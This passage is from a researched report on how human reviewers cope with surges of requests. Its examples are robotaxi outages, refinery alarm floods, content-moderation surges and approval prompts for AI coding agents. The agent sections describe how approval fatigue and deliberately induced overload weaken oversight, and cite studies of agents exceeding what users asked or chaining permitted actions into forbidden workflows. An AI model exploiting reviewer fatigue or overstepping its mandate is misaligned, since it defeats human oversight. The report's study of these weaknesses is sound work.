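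Smith presented these as speculation. Waymo's later account of a backlog makes a general loss of connection unlikely, since the requests were reaching reviewers. That account is consistent with the third explanation, as is the company's March statement that it had created a triage system to decide which operational problems to handle first. Neither proves that poor sorting caused the December delays.

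Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A reviewer may have to free one particular car before the rest can move. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent, because the reviewer sees separate requests and not the line of cars that produced them. Assuming independence can therefore lead an operator to handle requests in the wrong order as well as assign the wrong number of reviewers.

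Suppose five cars are waiting in a line, each has asked for help, and only the front car can move. If reviewers take the requests in random order, they will answer an average of two blocked cars before they reach the front one. A confirmation that an intersection is clear goes out of date within seconds, so those two cars will probably have to ask again. Serving the front car first requires no extra staff. The president of the city's firefighters' union has described the same pattern, in which cars travel in a long line and all stop when the first doesn't know what to do.

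### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights and added a way to mark a region as blacked out. Cars in a marked region have more context about why the lights are dark, so they can cross more decisively and send fewer requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also revised how its operations team responds to power outages, trained its hotline staff further, and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents. It did not say how many staff it could add.

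The regional marking is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it acts on the cause of the flood of requests. If a shared fault makes 300 agents in the example fleet ask for help at once, 14 reviewers need 7.5 hours to clear the backlog, or 45 minutes if one person's decision makes 90% of the requests unnecessary. The operator would need 50 reviewers on duty to get a similar result by hiring.

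The alert counts only requests about dark signals, the cause Waymo anticipated, so it would not respond to a rise in requests about flooded roads or crowds unless Waymo has built similar alerts for those. An alert on the total number of requests would respond to a new kind of problem, but it would give the operator less information about what to do. Someone still has to decide to mark the region, so the speed of that decision matters as much as the feature.

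The fire and emergency departments had recommended that Waymo feed the city's "avoid the area" messages directly into its software, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. In its filing, Waymo had argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission needed to address in its proceeding. The city disagreed and asked the commission to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet.

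### Wuhan, March 31, 2026

Wuhan police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that driverless cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, which has more than 1,000 vehicles in the city. A traffic officer said at least 100 had stopped. The police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, but were still investigating the cause the next day, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

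*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. He called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The doors opened, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

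Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central systems had probably broken, and that the driving software was less likely to be at fault. If he is right, the number of reviewers made almost no difference, because none of them could reach a car that had lost its connection. Many requests for help in Wuhan may never have arrived, unlike in San Francisco, where they arrived faster than people could answer them.

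This explanation may be incomplete. The passenger's car pulled off the main roadway only after its emergency call system responded, so Baidu could apparently reach the car by then. The connection may have returned gradually, or some channels may have kept working. In either case, some of the wait could have been due to an ordinary backlog.

The unanswered calls could be a different staffing failure. A passenger in a stopped car may call customer support, and the caller is usually frightened and wants to stay on the line. A hundred such calls would overwhelm a support team sized for lost phones and billing questions, even if a separate team of remote assistants was idle. The same fault could also have disabled the telephone system. Baidu had not commented publicly when Wang's article appeared.

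A few weeks later, the Chinese government responded by suspending new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, which stopped companies from adding vehicles or expanding to more cities (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

### San Francisco, July 4, 2026

Waymo had plenty of time to prepare for the second San Francisco event, when more than 100,000 people gathered on the waterfront for fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. It sent an employee to the city's emergency center, agreed to limit where passengers could order cars, and had a team ready to take manual control of stuck vehicles. Reports of stalled Waymos still began more than two hours before the show, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a reprint from the *New York Times*.

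Dozens of robotaxis got stuck, including more than 30 in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Several ran out of battery power and stayed in place for two hours because tow trucks couldn't reach them through the traffic. Some drivers were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

Waymo's cars were only part of the problem. Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people came than the city had expected, many in their own cars. The bridge was also closed. Waymo accepts that its vehicles contributed to the congestion but attributes the disruption to several factors.

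Koopman again pointed to staffing in ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), saying that Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, so they can't free 100 stuck cars at once. His arithmetic is right, but a shortage of that size should last minutes rather than hours. If Waymo still had 70 people on duty and 50 were busy with other cars, the remaining 20 could answer 100 six-minute requests in half an hour.

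He also said in the same interview that many people in the area lost cell phone service. This explains more than his previous point, because a car without a connection can't reach anyone for help. Even a connected car couldn't use advice if vehicles and pedestrians surrounded it. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), the mayor later wrote that manual overrides for public safety staff reportedly "did not work as designed". If so, staff standing next to a car could not always move it either.

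More reviewers would therefore have done little on July 4. The cars needed a clear road, a charge or a tow truck, and the crowd prevented all three. Reviewers also had limited time to respond, because a stopped electric car keeps using power for its computers and sensors, and no answer from a reviewer can move a car once its battery is empty. Deciding that afternoon to keep cars out of the area, or to send in only fully charged ones, would have helped. Waymo's restrictions on pickups did not achieve either.

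The fixes from December were of little use here because the traffic lights were working, so this incident doesn't show that they failed. A second large blackout would test them much better.

### Official responses and a quieter failure

In a July 8 letter, the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, described "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with emergency services and rejected the industry's habit of treating emergency scenes as rare exceptions. He summoned the companies to present fixes. How operators classify these scenes matters for staffing because they set the number of reviewers by what they consider normal.

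On August 14, the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). Waymo had nearly 4,000 vehicles by then. If it still had only the 70 people on duty that it had in February, each would cover 57 vehicles instead of 43, but the company may well have added staff since.

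Some shared faults never reach those people. In May, seven Waymos drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for construction, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), and Waymo temporarily took its cars off freeways while it worked on the software. One passenger told the *New York Times* that his car sped through the closed lane past workers while police shouted at it to stop. He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the freeway. According to Koopman, such cases happen because the cars often don't detect that they are in trouble, so they don't request help.

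## What a flood of requests does to the people who answer

In the staffing formulas, a reviewer works at the same speed and with the same care however long the queue is. Much of the evidence on what people actually do comes from industrial control rooms, where one fault can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes. Operators there fall behind and miss important alarms. Reviewers who approve agents' actions can keep up with almost any number of requests by approving them without reading them, so their failures are harder to see.

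### The Milford Haven explosion

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Liquid had been flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which could not handle it and broke.

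In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. They did not realize that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* summarizes the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The failings it lists include an excessive number of alarms, which made the operators' response less effective, and control panel graphics that gave no proper overview of the process. The refinery also tried to keep the unit running when it should have shut it down.

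More operators would have helped only if one of them had stopped reading alarms and compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out. A list of alarms doesn't prompt anyone to make that comparison, because each alarm covers a single measurement.

### How many alarms a person can handle

The main guides to alarm systems are EEMUA 191, from a British association of equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both set a target average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes in normal running. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) uses the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. It defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than 10 in 10 minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes, so a short lull above that rate doesn't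 end it. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in floods, or about seven hours a month.

EEMUA 191 also grades alarm rates by how well an operator is likely to cope. The table follows *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), which added the labels for 2–5 alarms in normal running and 10–20 after an upset.

| Alarms per operator in 10 minutes | In normal running | After a major upset |
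| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2–5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable, unless several alarms need a complex response |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
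| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive, and operators will very likely stop using the alarm system |

The limit of 10 has some basis in human performance. Reising and a different team had filmed operators in realistic simulator training and estimated that they took an average of about 49 seconds to respond to an alarm. Earlier workload research suggests that people should be busy no more than 80% of the time, so an operator can manage roughly one alarm a minute. At 49 seconds each, the 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken one operator about 3 hours and 45 minutes, and the two operators had a combined 22 minutes.

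The same 80% ceiling would limit the 14 reviewers in the example fleet to 112 requests an hour, only 12 more than usual. Random variation alone pushes requests above that limit in about one hour in ten, which does little harm if a quieter hour follows. But after a shared fault, the reviewers may be fully busy for five hours or longer.

### Measured floods and experiments

Reising and Montgomery collected one to three months of alarm records from each of 37 operator consoles, mainly at North American refineries and petrochemical plants. About a third of the consoles met the target of less than one alarm per 10 minutes on average. None stayed within the limit for upsets, which is 10 alarms in any 10-minute period. Two came close, never exceeding 20, while 24 exceeded 100 at least once.

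Actual performance was probably worse, because companies mostly supplied records from their better consoles, and the two best consoles may have had no upset in those months. The records are more than 20 years old, so plants may do better now. Still, a good average didn't mean that a console could handle an upset.

Experiments broadly support a limit near 10 alarms in 10 minutes. In *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers each worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator. Half the scenarios listed alarms by time and half grouped them by category. Performance dropped severely when the rate rose from 10 to 20 alarms in 10 minutes, and participants responded faster with the grouped display.

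Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* describes what appears to be the same experiment and a longer follow-up. In the first, students performed equally well at every rate from one to 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but at 20 the alarms began to queue. In the follow-up's hour-long sessions, long queues formed only at 30. The limit evidently depends on the task and the people, so an organization running agents should measure its own limit rather than use a figure from refineries.

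In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues independently varied the rate of alarms and the share of them that mattered, which usually change together. They asked 45 people to sort alarm messages while doing a second task. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2%, 6% or 10% of them were targets. Detection was worse at one message a second than at the slower rates, but the share of targets made no measurable difference. With only five people in each combination of rate and share, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It suggests that irrelevant requests do harm mainly by using up time, so they matter much more in a flood than when requests are few.

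### How plants reduce the flood

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that nobody needs. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that every alarm should be useful, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Many alarms don't meet this standard. Stanton and colleagues cite a study in which only 7% of alarms led the operator to act.

Engineers either review every alarm, which the industry calls rationalization, or start with the few that go off most often. Both can work well in normal operation. One site that Reising and Montgomery describe cut its alarms to about 6% of the original number in under three years, even though it added equipment. Another reduced its average alarm rate by about 75% in six months but still had high rates after major upsets. At a third, older units without rationalization had two to three times as many bursts of alarms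 as similar new units, although the new ones had suffered a complete shutdown. Companies volunteered these examples as successes, so they don't show how typical such results are.

Floods persist after this work because most of the alarms in them are accurate. When a compressor stops, dozens of pressures and flows leave their normal range. Each alarm would be useful alone, but together they hide that there is only one problem.

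Ranking alarms helps an operator decide which to read first. The guides suggest that about 80% should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Ranking works only if engineers give few alarms high priority, and even then it can fail in a large flood. At Milford Haven's rate of 250 alarms in 10 minutes, 5% would be about 12 high-priority alarms, which is itself a flood for one operator.

Plants can also suppress alarms that follow from something the operator already knows. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, the system can hide a "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm for the same measurement has gone off, or hide alarms from equipment that is out of service or in a mode such as startup. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a limited time.

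Suppressing alarms reduces their number, but the older experiments don't show that it helps people. Stanton and colleagues review a 1989 study of an advanced display that suppressed 80% of alarms and colored the rest by importance. Operators using it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. An earlier study of a logical suppression system also found no improvement. Stanton and colleagues suspect that operators had been using the seemingly redundant alarms to follow the disturbance as it developed, and had to search for that information once the alarms were gone. Displays have improved a great deal since the 1980s, so these results don't rule out suppression, but they are a reason to test it on people before relying on it.

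Suppressing requests from agents is probably safer in one respect than suppressing alarms in a plant. A plant's alarms describe different parts of one disturbance, whereas 300 agents stopped by the same outage mostly repeat one another, so a reviewer learns little from the last 290. Grouping the requests also lets a reviewer settle every case with the same cause in one decision.

Grouping similar requests can hide a case with a different cause. Suppose a login service fails and the software groups all 300 requests that report a refused login. The outage caused 297 of them, but the other three came from agents whose accounts the security team locked because someone stole their passwords. A reviewer who sees one group of 300 will not notice the three. They become visible only when the service returns and those agents are still locked out, so the software should bring back any suppressed request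 that is still unresolved after its supposed cause is fixed.

Finally, a control system can highlight the first alarm in a sequence, which is often closest to the cause. Operators otherwise lose the order of events, because acknowledged alarms on a traditional panel of warning lights look the same however long ago they appeared, and early alarms on a scrolling list move off the screen. Skilled operators also seem to need only a few good clues. In one study that Stanton and colleagues mention, when seven alarms appeared together, the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four and often used only one.

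The first alarm can still mislead. If a slow leak stops a pump, the pump's alarm may go off before the leak's. Similarly, the first agent to ask for help may just be the first that used the broken service. The time of the first request is more useful than which agent sent it, because a reviewer can compare that time with the times of recent software updates and outages.

### Why more escalation can mean less safety

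A reviewer who approves an action without reading it clears the request at once and leaves the same record as a careful decision would. Approval fatigue can therefore make a queue look better as oversight gets worse, though the wrong decisions may create more work later. A control room operator who ignores an alarm, by contrast, still has a disturbed plant to deal with.

Suppose a fleet takes 1,000 actions a day that could need approval, and 10 of them are dangerous. Software scores their risk and sends the riskiest 100 to a reviewer, including eight of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer reads carefully and catches 90% of the dangerous actions in the queue, they stop about seven. If the operator sends all 1,000 instead and the hurried reviewer catches only half, they stop five. Sending more requests reduces safety whenever the reviewer's accuracy falls by a larger factor than the number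 of dangerous actions in the queue rises. Here accuracy falls by a factor of 1.8, while that number rises by a factor of only 1.25.

A flood of requests with a shared cause is probably especially bad because the requests look alike, the first few are likely to be harmless, and the reviewer knows that hundreds are waiting. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, reviewers who trust automated output too much also stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they miss errors in the output. Attackers can also cause overload, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

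### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labeled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 dangerous enough to block. When simple rules could not settle an action, a language model scored its risk from 0 to 100, and the simulated system escalated the action if the score reached a threshold.

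The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then gets worse. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each review after C lowers the chance by two percentage points until it reaches 20%. With C at 25, that happens after 65 reviews. A low threshold sends the reviewer many safe actions, which use up the accurate reviews before some of the dangerous actions arrive. With a high threshold, dangerous actions go ahead without review.

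| Reviews before accuracy falls (C) | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if all are escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's model, escalating 64% to 72% of actions was therefore safer than escalating all of them. But Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and says the result follows directly from that assumption. The reviewer in the model also never rests or recovers.

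The test's high share of dangerous actions also makes the percentages a poor guide to a real fleet. Turan counts the 83 actions that need approval or blocking as dangerous, which is 66% of the set. The best escalation rates are close to that share, probably because the test contains so many dangerous actions. If only 1% of a fleet's actions were dangerous, the best rate could be far lower. The finding that the best rate depends on how much a reviewer can handle is more useful, and it supports Besanson's point about setting escalation rules and staffing together.

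Turan also asked how far reviewers would agree about risk, but used AI personas instead of human raters. A "cautious" persona called 45 of the actions safe, and a "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. Agreement among three personas was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree as much, some of what looks like fatigue in a reviewer's record will be differences of opinion. To detect fatigue, an operator would then have to compare each reviewer's decisions with their own earlier ones.

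### What people do when agents ask for approval

In the largest test with people, reviewers did much worse than Turan's perfect reviewer. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

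Some of that decline may come from differences between testers, since those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had no real project to protect. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check. But the catch rate was only 17% near the start, so fatigue cannot be the main problem. Most testers were apparently not reading the prompts closely even then.

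Approval rates from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93%. Even careful users would approve nearly all prompts if nearly all the commands were safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back sometimes. However, users may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, which rarely happens with a single command.

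In the same experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It uses a language model to judge each risky action, and since August 14, 2026, it has replaced action-by-action approval as the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans. The earlier article reports that the check did worse on real work, where it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic said then that the check was arguably a step backward for anyone who already reviewed every action carefully.

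An automated check can also create a flood of requests. If each of the 1,000 agents in the example fleet took one action a minute, a check that wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions would produce 240 blocks an hour, while 14 reviewers can handle 140 requests in that time. In Claude Code, most blocks never reach a person because the agent looks for a safer way to continue. It stops and asks for help after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Reviewers therefore get few requests on ordinary days, but if a faulty update made 300 agents try the same forbidden step, they could all reach the limit within minutes.

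Better prompts help people too, though they take time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. For example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what went into the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays.

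| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Hossain and colleagues' estimate of the difference between the last two displays is also compatible with no effect. Compared with the short description, the best display more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. If every request in the example fleet took twice as long, the offered load would rise from 10 to 20, and the fleet would need about 26 reviewers instead of 14 under the square-root rule. An operator that adopts a better display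 without adding reviewers could lose part of the benefit, because reviewers facing a growing queue will be tempted to skim.

With the plainest display, these volunteers caught 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's test. People probably stay more alert when every other request is bad than when they see only one in a long session. Dangerous requests are rare in real use, so Anthropic's figure may be closer to normal practice. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also made only 12 decisions each, so they had little chance to tire.

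Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

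The standing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the participants who used them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions, by 20 percentage points. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under their rules, they had personally approved 133. Fatigue alone does not easily explain this result, since people should pay more attention to 11 prompts than to 18. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and people who have written their own rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk. For a fleet operator, a rule reduces reviewers' work in a flood only if it settles the case in advance instead of referring it to a person.

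An operator also cannot find out how good the reviews are by asking the reviewers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. They ran tests and inspected output but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, so reviewers' activity is no better a measure of review quality than their confidence.

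Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how acceptance rates change as reviewers tire, rotating people between tasks, and removing targets that reward output volume. Rotating people and removing those targets are sensible, but acceptance rates are hard to interpret during a shared fault. If 300 agents ask to retry the same harmless step, a careful reviewer's approval rate will rise as much as a careless one's.

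None of these studies put reviewers through a sudden flood of agent requests, and Dhanorkar and colleagues note that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. An operator can collect some of the missing evidence by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that a reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic did in its experiment. In the example fleet, adding tests equal to 1% of requests would mean 24 a day, and four days of tests would be enough to estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points. A five-hour flood would include only about seven tests, so measuring how well people review during a flood would take many floods or a rehearsal.

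## How content moderation copes with sudden surges

Social media platforms regularly face floods of related decisions, and some publish figures on how they coped. Usually, software flags uploads that may break the rules, and users report others. These items wait in a queue until a human reviewer removes them or leaves them up. Uploaders can then appeal removals they think were wrong. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos each quarter, so they catch many of the software's mistakes before anyone loses a video.

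On a quiet day, most reports are unrelated. One may be about spam and the next about a dangerous dare, so each needs its own judgment. After a filmed attack, huge numbers of people may upload the same footage within hours. The items arrive much faster than usual, but most need the same decision.

### Christchurch, March 2019

On March 15, 2019, a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings live on Facebook. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that the broadcast had fewer than 200 views while it was live. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended.

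Facebook's rules for sorting reports then made a fast response less likely. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) explains that the company prioritized reports about live videos, but prioritized reports about recently ended live videos only if they concerned suicide. Users had reported this video for other reasons, so their reports went through different procedures. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the police, after about 4,000 views.

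Facebook's software had not flagged the broadcast because it had seen too few similar videos in training. Rosen warns that if more sensitive software flagged thousands of live-streamed video games, reviewers could miss a real attack among them.

By the time Facebook removed the original, at least one viewer had copied it. In the first 24 hours, the company removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them (about 80%) at upload, before anyone could see them, and removed the other 300,000 after users had posted them. These figures don't include copies Facebook missed. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* cites a later Facebook total of 4.5 million removed items related to the attack.

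Reviewing each of the 1.5 million copies of the video for one minute would have taken 25,000 hours. Facebook had about 15,000 content reviewers, who would provide an average of 86,000 hours a day if they worked 40-hour weeks. The copies would have taken almost 30% of one day's reviewing time, and people could have watched each copy until a reviewer reached it. But Facebook found only a little over 800 visually distinct versions, and reviewing each version once for a minute would take about 13 hours.

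### How a digital fingerprint works

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a string of numbers that software computes from a picture or video. After a reviewer decides to remove a video, the software stores its fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprint of every new upload. If the two are close enough, the software blocks the upload, so a reviewer doesn't have to judge the copy.

A simple method shrinks a video frame to an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each of the 64 cells is lighter or darker than average. The software then counts the cells that differ between two frames and reports a match if the count is within a chosen limit. Resizing a video changes few cells, but cropping it or filming it from a television screen at an angle shifts the picture on the grid and can change many.

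A higher limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent videos. If the cells of unrelated pictures agree only by chance, an average of 32 of the 64 will differ. The chance that 10 or fewer differ is about 1 in 100 million, and the chance that 14 or fewer differ is about 1 in 280,000. A platform that compares one frame from each of a million unrelated uploads with 800 stored fingerprints should then expect about 8 false matches with a limit of 10 and about 2,800 with a limit of 14. Practical systems can use longer fingerprints and more frames, but they face the same trade-off.

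Copies of the Christchurch video got past Facebook's matching because they had changed too much. Some people edited the video to defeat detection. Others changed it unintentionally by recording their screens or filming a television, and websites cut it into new formats. Facebook responded by matching the soundtrack too, which could identify copies whose picture no longer matched.

Facebook also simplified the decision by banning the video even in news reports or posts that condemned the attack. Reviewers didn't have to consider why someone had shared it, so one decision could apply to every copy. YouTube left news coverage up, so two uploads with the same footage could need different decisions.

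Companies share fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body with 39 members at the end of 2025. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the process. A member that finds terrorist content computes its fingerprint and adds it to a shared database, without any user data. If someone uploads the same content to a second platform, the match sends it to a human reviewer there, who decides what to do with it under that platform's own rules. Sharing a fingerprint helps other companies find the content quickly, but doesn't remove it from their sites.

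This caution is sensible because a wrong fingerprint repeats one reviewer's mistake wherever it matches. The database held about 2.4 million fingerprints at the end of 2025, and members had left feedback on only about 2% of them. In most of that feedback, members agreed with the original decision, but the fingerprints they commented on may not be representative.

### YouTube bypasses its reviewers

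People uploaded copies of the Christchurch mosque shootings video to YouTube at a rate of up to one a second. YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said in an interview that a few hours into the incident, the company decided to remove every video its software flagged, without waiting for human review (KETR, *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings*, 2019). YouTube also temporarily disabled several search functions, according to The Independent. It eventually removed tens of thousands of versions of the video.

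Mohan attributed the decision to the volume of uploads and the number of altered versions. One upload a second is 3,600 an hour, which would keep 60 reviewers busy if each video took a minute. That is a feasible number for a company of YouTube's size, although the software was surely flagging many other videos as well. Delay may have mattered more than the total workload, since a video can be copied again while it waits even ten minutes for a reviewer.

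YouTube expected to remove legitimate news reports by mistake and relied on their publishers to appeal. In effect, it postponed human review until after removal, so reviewers had to look only at the removals that someone disputed.

### Spring 2020: the same demand with fewer reviewers

A year later, the pandemic caused the opposite problem. People kept uploading videos, but YouTube had far fewer reviewers because it had kept its teams at home for their safety. It could either remove only what the remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove more videos without human review. YouTube chose the second and added staff to handle appeals.

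The table compares the last quarter before this change took full effect with the first quarter afterward. The exact numbers of appeals come from MyJoyOnline, the reinstatements from The Verge Today, and the total removals from Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | Roughly half as many | About 11 million |
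| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated | Just over 41,000 | More than 160,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

Uploaders appealed about 3% of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. The software was evidently making more mistakes than the usual combination of software and people. YouTube had accepted the extra mistakes, especially for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

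It is hard to say how many more mistakes there were. The 160,000 reinstated videos are about 1.5% of all removals, which is close to a minimum for the error rate, although some may have come from appeals in an earlier quarter. The 50% success rate of appeals probably greatly overstates the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But many owners of wrongly removed videos may not have bothered to appeal. According to Axios, 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against accounts, for most videos removed without human review, which gave uploaders less reason to object.

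If one in ten of the removals that nobody appealed was wrong, YouTube left over a million mistakes uncorrected, more than six times the number it corrected. Rechecking a random sample of removals would have given a much better estimate of the number of mistakes than counting appeals.

Automation saved a lot of human work. Each day that quarter, YouTube removed about 120,000 videos and received about 3,600 appeals. It later brought human moderators back. YouGov cites a *Financial Times* report that the automated systems had been "over-zealous".

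### Crisis protocols and surges since 2025

GIFCT created a crisis protocol after Christchurch and revised it in September 2025. If an attacker's own footage is spreading, GIFCT's board can declare a "perpetrator content incident". GIFCT then alerts its members and the affected government, and members add fingerprints of the footage to the shared database. GIFCT ends the incident when enough time has passed and members have reported how often people still try to upload new versions. For other attacks, it can share information about the attacker's online accounts or issue an advisory while the facts are unclear.

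After an attack near Moscow in December 2025, GIFCT members added about 6,681 visually distinct items in under 32 hours, or one every 17 seconds (GIFCT, *Incident Response*, 2025). That is about eight times the number of versions Facebook found after the Christchurch attack, although the GIFCT figure includes still images and comes from many companies. Neither figure counts individual copies.

Most surges are much smaller. GIFCT reports about 110 distinct items after an attack in San Diego in May 2026 (GIFCT, 2026) and about 45 in a March incident (GIFCT, 2026). The largest of these three surges produced almost 150 times as many items as the smallest, so an average of past events would be a poor guide to how many reviewers the next one needs. Surges can also overlap. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists activations for two separate incidents on October 23, 2026. These were among 28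 activations in 2026 up to November 10, twice as many as in all of 2025, though part of the increase may come from the revised protocol's wider scope.

The formal decision to activate a protocol can take time. GIFCT lists the San Diego incident under May 18 but activated its protocol at 11:18 the next morning, though members were already exchanging information by then. After the Christchurch attack, Facebook had to deal with 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day, so a protocol that starts the next day may miss much of the peak.

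Fingerprints also help less when one event produces many original videos, because a fingerprint of one bystander's video doesn't match another's. AP News' *Widespread availability of graphic Charlie Kirk shooting video shows content moderation challenges* (2025) reported that video was available almost at once, from several angles and at different speeds, when the activist was shot in Utah in September 2025. GIFCT issued only an advisory, because its main protocol covers footage filmed by the attacker or an accomplice.

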